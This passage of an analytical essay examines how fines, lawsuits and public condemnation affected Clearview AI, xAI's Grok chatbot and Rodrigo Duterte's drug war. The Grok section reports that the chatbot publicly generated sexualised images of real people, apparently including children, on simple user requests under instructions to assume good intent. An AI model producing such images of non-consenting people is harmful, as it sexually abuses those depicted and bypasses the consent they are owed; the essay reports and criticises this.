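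Clearview's US government business is harder to total because federal, state and local agencies buy separately. One customer is Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which Cushing and Masnick's blog Techdirt described in July 2026 as "throwing money at Clearview AI". Lawyers who had seen Clearview's confidential accounts put the company's value at about $225 million in January 2024. By then, regulators had imposed every fine in the table except the Dutch one.

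### Whether notoriety cost Clearview customers

Clearview did lose its private customers. noyb says that Walmart and Bank of America once used its software, and people suing Clearview also sued the department store Macy's for being a customer. Since May 2022 at the latest, Clearview has supplied only government agencies and their contractors. Clearview faced huge damages under an Illinois law that exempts some government contractors, which is a likelier reason for the change than embarrassment. The lawsuits under that law followed the newspaper's exposé, so publicity contributed by alerting people who could sue.

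Publicity probably affected police differently. The article that alarmed privacy campaigners also showed detectives across the United States that software could identify a stranger by face. When campaigners warn that Clearview can identify anyone within seconds, they are describing a tool detectives want to buy. Police chiefs can also defend the purchase, because Clearview's database has helped solve crimes and clear people who were wrongly accused, as a US district judge noted. Among police, exposure may have brought Clearview more business than it drove away, which would make the police part of R negative.

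This is an inference from what police want. Even if Clearview had more police customers after 2020, that would not prove the publicity helped, because its database was also growing and becoming more useful.

European regulators' decisions may have put off customers, even though Clearview ignored the rulings. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*, the Dutch regulator said that Clearview's violations make it illegal to use the company's services. The regulator cannot easily punish Clearview in New York, but it can punish a Dutch organisation that hires the company. Sweden's regulator had already found in 2021 that Swedish police had used Clearview illegally. Meyer (2021) reported that Clearview said that year it had never had a contract with an EU customer. Both statements could be true if the Swedish officers used the software without a contract.

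### Does European law apply?

Clearview's main answer to the fines is that European law does not apply to it. When France fined the company in 2022, Hoan Ton-That, then its chief executive, replied that it had no customers or offices there and that EU privacy law did not cover it (Fortune, 2024). Many people would accept a similar argument from an American newspaper fined by a foreign government for writing about that country's citizens.

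However, the GDPR covers some companies with no presence in Europe, including those whose use of personal data is related to monitoring the behaviour of people there. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU, and its courts have examined Clearview's argument more closely than anyone else.

In 2023 a British tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner, the country's privacy regulator, had no power to fine Clearview. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025, in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)*. It held that a company can monitor behaviour just by automatically collecting, sorting and storing personal data for possible later use, without any human watching. It also held that the law covers a company whose work is related to monitoring by somebody else, such as its clients.

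Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026) sets out the three disputed questions in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. His account relies on a written argument by Privacy International, which supports the Commissioner, so it may make Clearview's side look weaker than it did in court.

| Question | Clearview | The Commissioner and Privacy International |
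|---|---|---|
| Does Clearview itself monitor people's behaviour? | No | Yes |
| Is its work related to monitoring by its clients? | No | Yes |
| Does working for foreign governments put it outside British law? | Yes | No, only the governments themselves can claim that protection |

Privacy International says the Commissioner must win if Clearview itself monitors people, because Clearview claims no immunity for its own activities. If only its clients do the monitoring, the judges must answer the other two questions. Clearview has a serious point on the last one, because courts are normally reluctant to let one country regulate another's policing, and an order to delete pictures would limit what American detectives could find. But if working for a foreign police force were enough to exempt a private company, British residents would have no protection from any company that sold only to foreign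 governments.

Clearview also argued that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). This is presumably because it cannot reliably tell which of its billions of pictures show British residents. The risk may explain why Clearview has spent years fighting a £7.5 million fine in Britain but, according to noyb, did not challenge the EU decisions. If the Commissioner won, Clearview would not have to pay the fine straight away, because the lower tribunal would still have to decide whether it had broken the law.

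Clearview fits much of the definition of a shameless actor, since it collects data openly and has carried on after several regulators told it to stop. It also disputes whether those regulators have any authority over it, and a tribunal once agreed. When some US states passed biometric privacy laws, which plainly did apply to it, Clearview either let their residents opt out or stopped doing business there. This is consistent with a sincere belief that only American law binds it, but a company that obeys whoever can punish it would have done the same.

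### Fines with nothing to seize

To collect an unpaid fine, a regulator needs something to seize, such as a bank account, an office or money that a local customer owes. Clearview says it has no European customers, and it has shown no sign of keeping money or staff in the EU. A regulator could ask an American court to help, but US courts generally refuse to collect other countries' fines. Even delivering the decision can be difficult, because Clearview has not appointed the EU representative that the GDPR requires.

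In the compliance inequality, L is large here, but q, the chance that someone actually imposes the penalty, is close to zero. If the chance of collecting were 1%, fines of €95.7 million would have an expected cost of less than €1 million. The remaining loss is mostly reputational, and the people who read about a privacy fine and disapprove are rarely the people who buy Clearview's software.

The unpaid fines still give Clearview a reason to stay out of the European market, because regulators would have something to seize if it opened an office in Paris or took payments from a Dutch customer. Its absence protects Europeans from having their own police look them up in the database, but doesn't remove their pictures from it.

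Ireland's Data Protection Commission has also collected very little, for a different reason. It polices many of the largest American technology companies for the whole EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. By September 2026 it had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, less than half of 1%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Companies such as Google and Meta have plenty of money and staff in Dublin, but an Irish court must confirm a fine before it becomes payable, and appeals can delay that confirmation for years.

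The commission fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024. Two years later, Ireland's Supreme Court had yet to hear an appeal on preliminary issues in the case (The Irish Times, *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge*, 2026). At 4% interest, keeping €310 million for two years is worth about €25 million. Unless a court later adds interest, an appeal can pay for itself even if the company expects to lose.

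Ireland could collect more in fines by speeding up its courts, but that would not help the Dutch regulator. Clearview did not object to the Dutch fine in time and can no longer appeal, but the regulator still has no assets to seize.

### What Illinois law achieved

Illinois had two advantages over the European regulators. Clearview is an American company, so American courts can enforce their orders against it. And the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue a company that collects their face data without consent, and claim $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. If a million Illinois residents each won $1,000, Clearview would owe $1 billion, more than four times its estimated value.

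The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and five other groups sued in May 2020. They settled two years later, and a court turned the main terms into an order that it could enforce. ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* contains these terms:

| What Clearview agreed to | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Keep private companies and individuals across the US out of the database, with some exceptions | Permanently, unless the law changes |
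| Keep Illinois state and local agencies, including police, out of it | Five years, until May 2027 |
| Let Illinois residents ask it to block their pictures | No end date |
| Filter out photographs tagged as uploaded in Illinois | Five years, until May 2027 |
| Pay $250,000 in legal costs and $50,000 to advertise the opt-out | Once |

Clearview admitted no wrongdoing. It called the settlement "a huge win", according to Biometric Update's *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU*, and had some reason to. The agreement did not affect its work for federal agencies or for police outside Illinois. Residents who want to opt out must first send Clearview a photograph of themselves. Clearview promised to delete the facial vectors it had made before it left the private market, but the same clause allowed it to make them again.

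The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* adds that an exception in Illinois law let Clearview keep offering the database to banks. Ton-That said the company had no plans to sell access to anyone except government agencies. The agreement's wording suggests that Clearview had stopped selling to private customers before it signed. Clearview could have reversed that business decision at any time until the settlement made it a court order.

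A settlement that cost Clearview $300,000 limited its conduct more than €95.7 million in European fines did. A company that disobeys an American court order can face further penalties from a court that can reach its bank accounts. The Seventh Circuit found that Clearview's only customers since the settlement had been government bodies and their contractors.

People across the country also sued for damages in separate cases, which a federal court combined. Clearview was too short of cash to make a large payment, and the retired judge who mediated said it could not afford even a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars. The two sides instead agreed that Clearview would pay 23% of its value if it went public or was sold. That share would have been worth about $51.75 million at the January 2024 valuation. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could sell the claim or demand 17% of Clearview's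 revenue since the settlement's approval.

All eight original representatives of the people suing refused this deal, and their lawyers replaced them. Two others objected that it would tie people's compensation to the growth of the business they had sued to stop. Public Citizen, the campaign group that brought their appeal, also complained that people could give up their claims and receive nothing. The lawyers who negotiated the deal feared that winning at trial would bankrupt Clearview and leave their clients with little or no money.

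In July 2026 the appeals court cancelled the settlement's approval because nobody had negotiated on behalf of the people who would receive the least. An Illinois resident would have received ten shares of the money, residents of California, New York and Virginia five each, and everyone else one. The judges saw no inherent problem with paying people from Clearview's future value or with letting it carry on collecting faces, so the two sides could return with a similar deal.

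These cases show the limits of large damages. A court cannot collect more than a company has, so raising damages from $1,000 to $10,000 per person would not have deterred Clearview much more. An order to stop doing something can work against a company with no money, if a court can enforce it.

### The criminal complaint against executives

Since fines had failed, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers on 28 October 2025, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The GDPR lets EU countries make some breaches a crime, and Austria has done so. Max Schrems of noyb said that cross-border criminal procedures exist even for stolen bikes.

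The Dutch regulator was considering a similar approach. According to Biometric Update, its chairman said directors are already liable if they know their company is breaking the GDPR and have the authority to stop it but don't.

Personal liability addresses a gap in the other penalties. P&O Ferries paid for its chief executive's decision, while he kept his job and collected a bonus. A prison sentence falls on the person who made the decision, who cannot pass it on to shareholders. Enforcing it also doesn't depend on finding company property in Europe, since an executive may fly to a conference in Vienna even if the company has never had a bank account there.

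But a complaint only asks prosecutors to act. They would then have to prove a case against particular people, which is harder than finding that a company broke a rule. Clearview's managers could say they honestly believed that European law did not apply to them, and point to the British tribunal that agreed in 2023. Their position is weaker in Austria, because its regulator ruled against Clearview in May 2023 and they could hardly claim after that that nobody had told them.

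The United States is also unlikely to extradite its own citizens for conduct that is not a crime there, so the threat would probably work as a travel restriction. That might matter little to a founder who owns much of the company and has no ties to Europe, but more to a manager who has family there or hopes to work for a European company later. An arrest warrant could therefore make it harder for Clearview to recruit, even if police never arrested anyone.

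Governments could also misuse this kind of liability. If Austria can prosecute an American executive for copying public photographs in New York, a dictatorship could claim the same right over an executive whose website hosts its critics. European countries could reduce that danger by prosecuting only when managers had ignored an independent court's ruling that their law applied to the company. Clearview would not yet clearly meet that standard in the EU, because regulators made the decisions against it there and it never challenged them in court.

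## Grok and the sexualised images

Clearview could ignore European regulators because it had no European business to lose. Elon Musk's AI company xAI had more to lose when users began using its chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs in late 2025. xAI owned the social network X, which has more than 500 million users, an office in Paris, and apps that Apple and Google can remove from their stores.

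### xAI's earlier record

xAI already had a habit of publishing safety documents late. After producing only a draft framework for the Seoul deadline in February 2025, it missed its own target of finishing the document within three months. On 9 July 2025 it released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, without a report on safety testing. The day before, Grok's account on X had been praising Adolf Hitler.

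Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless". Both worked for xAI's competitors. Google had also published a safety report weeks late that spring. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but outsiders could not check this because xAI had not released the results.

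In August 2025 xAI published a report on Grok 4 and a finished framework. The criticism may have prompted this, but the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models also took effect that month. The framework was undemanding. One of its thresholds let xAI release a model that answered dishonestly almost half the time on an honesty test.

Frameworks like this mostly concern weapons and loss of control, so following one would not have stopped a chatbot from undressing people in images. xAI had made a more relevant promise by signing the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates AI systems, writes in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that signatories agree to identify risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. It adds that the EU's AI Office can open an investigation based on that promise.

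### How the images spread

Grok has its own account on X. A user who mentions it in a reply gets a public answer, which can include a picture. In August 2025 xAI launched a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's website, and through December users increasingly asked the X account to undress people in other users' photographs. A plain request such as "put her in a bikini" was enough.

On 31 December Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. Requests were already rising, so Musk's posts cannot explain the whole fourteenfold increase, but they advertised the feature to a huge audience.

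*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the first large study of the images, found recognisable public figures in only 6% of them. Of the replies in which users mentioned Grok, 97.5% were to somebody else's post. Some teenagers had posted photographs of themselves with harmless requests, such as to appear as a ballerina. Under one of these posts, other users asked Grok to put the girl in a bikini and an SS uniform, and Grok produced the images.

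Three teams estimated how many of the images were sexualised.

| Who counted | When Grok posted the images | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000, with no filter for content | 53% showed people in minimal attire, such as bikinis or underwear |
| Conger and colleagues, for the New York Times | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% probably showed sexualised images of women |
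| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | A random 20,000 from more than 4.6 million | 65% showed sexualised images of men, women or children |

All three relied on AI models to classify the pictures. Bouchaud checked 100 by hand, and the New York Times team checked a selection. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, got a higher figure partly because it counted men and children as well as women. None of the definitions depends on consent. Musk's own bikini picture would have met the centre's definition, and the totals probably include pictures that people requested of themselves.

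### What the figure of 23,000 measures

News reports often repeated the centre's estimate that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualised images of children. The centre found 101 such images in its sample of 20,000 and assumed the same share among everything Grok had posted. With the totals given in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the calculation is

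101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300.

Each image in the sample represents about 231 images on X. Sampling error gives the estimate a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for any mistakes about age.

The figure is a count of sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, and several images could show the same child. It covers only images that Grok's account posted publicly on X between 29 December and 8 January, so it excludes any that users made privately in Grok's app or on its website. An image counted as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Some of these images would be criminal in most countries, but the centre's method could not show that all were.

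The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The 23,000 figure was an estimate, not a minimum, and it covered a broader category of images than the legal term "child sexual abuse material".

Bouchaud's study suggests a lower number. About 2% of its images, or roughly 400, showed people who looked 18 or younger, but most of these were not sexualised. Bouchaud checked them by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women, some of them very young, in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of the sample, compared with the centre's 0.5%. The same rate across all 4.62 million images would give about 7,000. The rate may not hold, because most of Bouchaud's sample predates the surge and his category was narrower. Even so, the true number could be well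 below 23,000 but still in the thousands.

### What X did, and what had just happened

X tightened its rules in two steps over about two weeks.

| Date | What had just happened | What Musk, X or xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Requests to undress people had been rising all month | Musk shared the bikini picture |
| 2 to 4 January | Press reports spread, and French prosecutors widened an existing inquiry into X | xAI sent journalists its automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies"; Musk and X warned users against making illegal content |
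| 8 to 9 January | The British regulator Ofcom had demanded an explanation by 9 January, and the European Commission had ordered X to keep its documents on Grok | X limited image-making through Grok's account to paying subscribers |
| 14 January | Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, three US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove the apps, and Ofcom and California had opened investigations | X barred everyone from using Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing |

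X put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", according to a statement quoted by TechSpot. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that in the same week Grok's account posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards" and a promise of urgent fixes. The account's posts are a language model's answers to users, so they are poor evidence of what xAI's managers thought, although journalists widely treated this one as a company statement.

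Limiting access to subscribers greatly reduced the number of images. AI Forensics complained that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability", since subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images. Verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. X could argue that payment details make abusers easier to trace, though that would have done little to help a woman in one of the pictures.

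X seems to have tightened its filters further before announcing it. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half at the turn of the year to under 10% by 13 and 14 January. X's announcement said it would also block such images of real people in places where they were illegal. On the same day, Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, "literally zero". His denial did not address the estimates, which mostly concern children in swimwear or underwear and so do not directly contradict it.

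When the only pressure came from press reports, the response was jokes, an automated insult and a warning to users. X changed the product only after regulators set deadlines, and it closed the subscriber loophole only after two countries had blocked Grok and its place in the app stores was in doubt. This order suggests that the threat to X's markets mattered more than embarrassment. X also blocked images according to local law, which suggests the same thing.

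The evidence for any single cause is weak, however, because so much happened within a week. India had already ordered X to remove unlawful content and review Grok's technology, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. X may also have needed time to build a filter. But it could have switched off image editing while its engineers worked, and it showed that it could restrict access quickly when it imposed the limit to subscribers.

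Outsiders also cannot read what X told Ofcom on 9 January. When someone requested the reply under freedom-of-information law, Ofcom said another law prohibits it from disclosing information it obtains about a business while regulating it (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

### Images that remained obtainable

The new rules stopped the most public abuse but left gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then largely ignored requests to show women in bikinis, but still made images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The rules did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could make sexual content in private.

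On 20 January, AI Forensics found that people could still use Grok to make sexualised images of individuals. It also analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok, and the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it involved politicians, and some involved people who might be minors. AI Forensics reported the material to the French authorities. It does not explain how it chose the conversations, so they may not be typical of how people use Grok.

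Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The article appeared in October but gives no date for the test, so it is not evidence that the problem persisted into the autumn.

Broadly, xAI restricted Grok most where regulators had the clearest power over it, and left sexual content available where they had less. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms, applies to X but did not cover Grok's separate website and apps, according to AI Forensics. In February Ofcom (2026) described similar limits on how Britain's Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots.

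### X's reports on its own risks

The Digital Services Act was meant to catch this kind of danger before it did harm. It requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the serious risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children, but the platforms write the risk reports themselves.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, even though X had built the tool, which can generate images, into its service. AI Forensics noticed that X named generative AI in general as a significant source of risk without mentioning its own chatbot.

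Vergnolle examines how X and Grok's three variants fit together legally and technically. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it even if Grok belongs to a different company. The Act also requires platforms to assess a feature that is likely to have a critical impact before they introduce it, so it would be a weak defence for X to say that image editing spread only after it had written the reports. British law similarly requires a new risk assessment before any significant change to a service.

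The reports also treated child protection mainly as checking users' ages and keeping minors away from adult content. That approach does little for a child whose photograph someone else uploads. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on X as a "low risk item".

A company that writes its own risk report can leave out an embarrassing product without lying. Outside auditors may check every statement in the report and still miss what it left out. The Commission could prevent such omissions by specifying which connected services a platform's report must cover.

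X would also have needed staff to act on an honest assessment. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

### Investigations and lawsuits

No regulator or court had ruled on xAI's responsibility for the images by early December 2026.

| Who | What the case concerns | Latest position |
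|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Whether X did enough to protect people in Britain from illegal content | Open since 12 January, with no findings by mid-October |
| European Commission | Whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building in Grok | Open since January |
| French investigating judges | Sexualised deepfakes, Holocaust denial and alleged abuse of X's algorithms | Judges took charge in May |
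| Jess Asato, a British MP | Misuse of private information and breaches of data-protection law | No court order by late October |
| Virginia and Oregon | Allegedly weak safeguards on Grok | Lawsuits filed in November |

Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw from a platform, or to make internet providers block it (Ofcom, 2026). In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found a separate fault that let some users see pornography without proving their age, which X fixed as soon as Ofcom raised it.

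French investigators have gone furthest. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reports that police searched X's Paris office in February with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. Musk did not attend an interview on 20 April. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), the prosecutor then asked judges to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a stage that can lead to a trial. If they do not appear, the judges can issue a warrant with the same effect. In August, Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was calling for the same step in a forthcoming book.

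Jess Asato, a Labour MP who had campaigned against AI undressing tools, sued xAI in June. She says that after she criticised Grok in public, users made images of her in a bikini and a video in which men drugged her and prepared to assault her. X repeatedly rejected complaints about the material and removed it only after a lawyer intervened, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). She wants damages and a court order requiring xAI to delete the images and permanently prevent Grok from producing more. xAI had not filed a defence by July.

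Her case may depend on Grok's written instructions. The News International's *UK lawmaker sues Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualised images* (2026) reports that they barred Grok from helping users who were "clearly trying to engage in criminal activity". Her lawyers say the instructions also placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and required Grok to assume good intent. Users who ask for a stranger to be put in a bikini rarely state a criminal purpose, so a model following these instructions would usually comply. If the court accepts this account, xAI could hardly blame users alone.

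Virginia and Oregon make a similar argument, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes générés* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Wired article. They are suing X and its owner, SpaceX, which bought xAI in February. The states claim the companies chose weak safeguards to attract users to a lagging product. They also allege xAI sent tens of thousands of incomplete reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material, which could not act on 90% of them.

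xAI has gone to court over the same question from the other side. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes this as its first case against a user.

The EU's ban on AI undressing tools took effect in the first week of December. It is part of the AI Act, which regulates AI systems as products, so it may apply to the website and apps that the Digital Services Act did not cover. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule as much as it needed to enforce its existing ones. But a rule about the tool itself would let regulators act without first showing that X's risk report was inadequate.

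### Whether publicity helped X

X may have gained from the attention. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that engagement over four days had been the highest in X's history. He did not mention the images, and the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, during those four days must have drawn much of the traffic. This evidence does not show that the scandal was good for business, but it suggests that it had not driven many users away.

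Vergnolle cites a March report in Le Monde that French prosecutors thought Musk might have deliberately encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value. Musk's posts on 31 December fit that theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that he found the trend funny and did not think about the consequences. Nobody has published figures for how many people subscribed in January to keep using the feature.

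Each critical article also showed more people what Grok could do. In the compliance inequality, this could make part of R negative, as police interest in face recognition may have done for Clearview. Unlike in Clearview's case, criticism of Grok also created new targets. When Ofcom posted a statement about the images, Grok's account replied with the regulator's logo in a bikini, according to Newswav's *‘Abusive’ AI undressing trend is taking over X*. Asato became a target because she had spoken out, and other women will have noticed. A watchdog that relies on victims to come forward will hear from fewer of them if doing so invites more abuse.

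### The free-speech defence

Musk has repeatedly argued that British online regulation, including the Online Safety Act, threatens free speech. In January he accused the government of looking for an excuse to censor X. Part of his argument deserves an answer, because a blanket ban on altering pictures of real people would catch abuse but also satire that puts politicians in ridiculous clothes. A government hostile to its critics could also do great damage with a law that lets a regulator seek to have a whole platform blocked.

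Ofcom replies that it judges whether platforms have suitable protections and does not tell them which posts to remove. It also says that X can protect people in Britain without changing what users elsewhere see. Most of the pictures had little to do with politics. Public figures appeared in only 6% of Bouchaud's sample, and about a third of those figures were politicians.

X's own rules are a bigger problem for this defence. When it announced the January restrictions, X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content, so it accepted the norm that its critics accused it of breaking. It disagreed with them about whether responsibility for the pictures lay with the person who requested them or with the company whose software generated them and posted them from the company's own account.

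Other websites had offered undressing tools for years without causing such an outcry, as Musk's supporters could fairly complain, but few of them worked in public or on Grok's scale. Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. They estimate that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

### How far X gave way

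In early January, X came close to being a shameless actor. The pictures were public, the company left the tool running, and its owner joked about it. The term fits less well after 14 January, when X removed part of the feature for all users. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access to Grok within weeks, after X assured them it was taking steps to prevent abuse.

X has made concessions on other matters when a regulator had leverage. In May it promised Ofcom it would review suspected terrorist and hate content faster, and by October it had met the first targets. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that in July the European Commission accepted X's proposals for fixing breaches that had led to a €120 million fine in December 2025. The fine concerned matters such as X's misleading blue checkmarks, so X's response is evidence of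 how it treats regulators in general, not of how it handled Grok.

X's concessions have been narrow, and none included an admission of responsibility for the images. In ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026), Asato compares xAI to a carmaker that recalls a faulty model, arguing that fixing the fault does not undo the harm already done. Leverage over X's future business could end most of the public undressing, but only a court can make the company compensate the people already harmed.

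Blocks and app stores also worked faster than investigations. Indonesia and Malaysia acted within two weeks of Musk's bikini post, whereas Ofcom was still gathering evidence nine months after it opened its case. But a block punishes every user of a service, and Apple and Google answer to nobody when they decide which apps to keep. A regulator with the power to suspend one feature temporarily, subject to quick court review, could act almost as fast and do less damage.

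European regulators may find X harder to influence in future because the US government has started to defend it. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that in September the Justice Department applied to the EU's General Court to support X's challenge to the €120 million fine. It was the department's second intervention in three months on behalf of one of Musk's companies. The Commission said it was ready to defend the fine, but it now has to weigh any penalty over Grok against the risk of a dispute with Washington.

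## Duterte's drug war and the International Criminal Court

A president who commands the police has little to fear from regulators while in office, so disapproval can restrain him mainly through voters and other governments. Rodrigo Duterte, president of the Philippines from June 2016 to June 2022, promised before his election to have drug dealers killed. He had been mayor of Davao City for more than 22 years and offered its methods as a model for the country.

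After Duterte took office, police began raiding poor neighbourhoods, and usually reported that the suspects they killed had fought back. Unidentified gunmen, often on motorcycles, killed many more people. AsiaOne's *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte led 'slaughter of civilians', prosecutors say at ICC trial* (2026) gives the official total, but other bodies have published higher ones.

| Who counted | Period | Deaths |
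|---|---|---|
| Philippine law enforcement agencies | July 2016 to May 2022 | 6,252 |
| ACLED, a research group that tracks political violence | 2016 to late 2021 | At least 7,742 |
| UN human rights office | Mid-2016 to mid-2020 | At least 8,663 |
| Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court (ICC) | July 2016 to March 2019 | 12,000 to 30,000 |

The official total covers only deaths in anti-drug operations. The highest estimates include killings by unidentified gunmen, and nobody knows how many of those gunmen worked for the police and how many had motives unrelated to the campaign.

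### Condemnation abroad and approval at home

Criticism began within weeks. Amnesty International reported in early 2017 that police officers were receiving payments for killings and planting evidence on the dead. Agnès Callamard, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, criticised the campaign repeatedly, and Duterte threatened to slap her. In July 2019 the UN Human Rights Council voted 18 to 14, with 15 abstentions, to adopt a resolution proposed by Iceland that requested a report on the killings. Duterte mocked Iceland as a country with no crime and nothing but ice, and his government suspended talks on loans and grants from the countries that had backed the resolution.

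Duterte's public statements about the killings varied. In September 2016 he said he would be "happy to slaughter" three million drug addicts, and that December he said he had personally killed suspects as mayor. In 2018 he said that his only sin was the extrajudicial killings, but his spokesman said he had not meant it literally. He also defended the campaign on principle, telling his critics that year, "Your concern is human rights, mine is human lives." ABC News' *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court* (2026) notes that he has denied authorising extrajudicial killings. He therefore fits the definition of a shameless actor only some of the time, although the killings continued whatever he said.

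Social Weather Stations, a Philippine polling institute, regularly asked people whether they were satisfied with Duterte. Its net rating is the percentage who were satisfied minus the percentage who were dissatisfied.

| Survey | Net satisfaction | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | +64 | The campaign's first three months |
| June 2017 | +66 | A year of killings and foreign criticism |
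| September 2017 | +48 | Police had killed a 17-year-old, Kian delos Santos |
| June 2018 | +45 | Duterte had called God "stupid" |
| December 2019 | +72 | The UN vote that July |
| June 2022 | +81 | He was leaving office |

Foreign condemnation did not visibly hurt Duterte. His rating fell most after events that Filipinos had seen or heard for themselves. Security cameras had filmed officers dragging delos Santos away before his death, which made it hard to believe that he had died in a gunfight. Duterte took the police off the campaign that October, though they returned within two months.

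In a December 2016 survey by the same institute, 85% of Filipinos were satisfied with the anti-drug campaign, but 94% thought it important to catch suspects alive. The public therefore partly met Van Erp's condition that the audience must share the norm, here the one against killing, but many people seem to have cared more about crime. Most of the dead were also poor, so better-off voters had less reason to fear for their own families.

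Fear may have inflated Duterte's ratings. In 2021 the political scientists Yuko Kasuya and Hirofumi Miwa let people reveal their support for him indirectly, by saying only how many statements on a list applied to them. Far fewer people seemed to support him by this measure than when asked openly. Even so, he won the election for mayor of Davao by a landslide in a secret ballot in May 2025, while detained in The Hague.

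### Why condemnation can help its target

Voters who distrust the political establishment may count its disapproval in a candidate's favor. Oliver Hahl, Minjae Kim and Ezra Zuckerman Sivan tested this idea in *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue* (2018). They argued that a candidate who openly breaks a norm gives up the respect of the people who uphold it. If voters believe those people have betrayed them, this sacrifice makes the candidate's claim to be on their side more credible.

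The researchers ran two online experiments about an imaginary college election. They assigned participants to one of two artificial groups so that existing political loyalties could not affect the results. A challenger from one group ran against the incumbent. In some versions the challenger behaved properly, and in others he or she told an obvious lie and appealed to prejudice. They also varied whether the incumbent's government seemed legitimate. In the first experiment, the illegitimate incumbent betrayed the group they were supposed to represent, and in the second, the incumbent unfairly favoured newcomers over an established group.

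Participants found the lying challenger authentic when they belonged to the group with a grievance and the system looked illegitimate. Belonging to the challenger's group was not enough. A survey after the 2016 US presidential election had similar results. Many of Donald Trump's voters accepted that one of his statements about global warming was false but saw it as a protest against the elite.

Duterte campaigned as a coarse provincial mayor against a wealthy establishment in Manila, so the theory fits him well. But the experiments were about lies and insults, and voters who forgive those might not forgive murder. The experiments also don't show how many Filipinos thought their political system was illegitimate. Some of his supporters probably just wanted less crime and put up with the rest.

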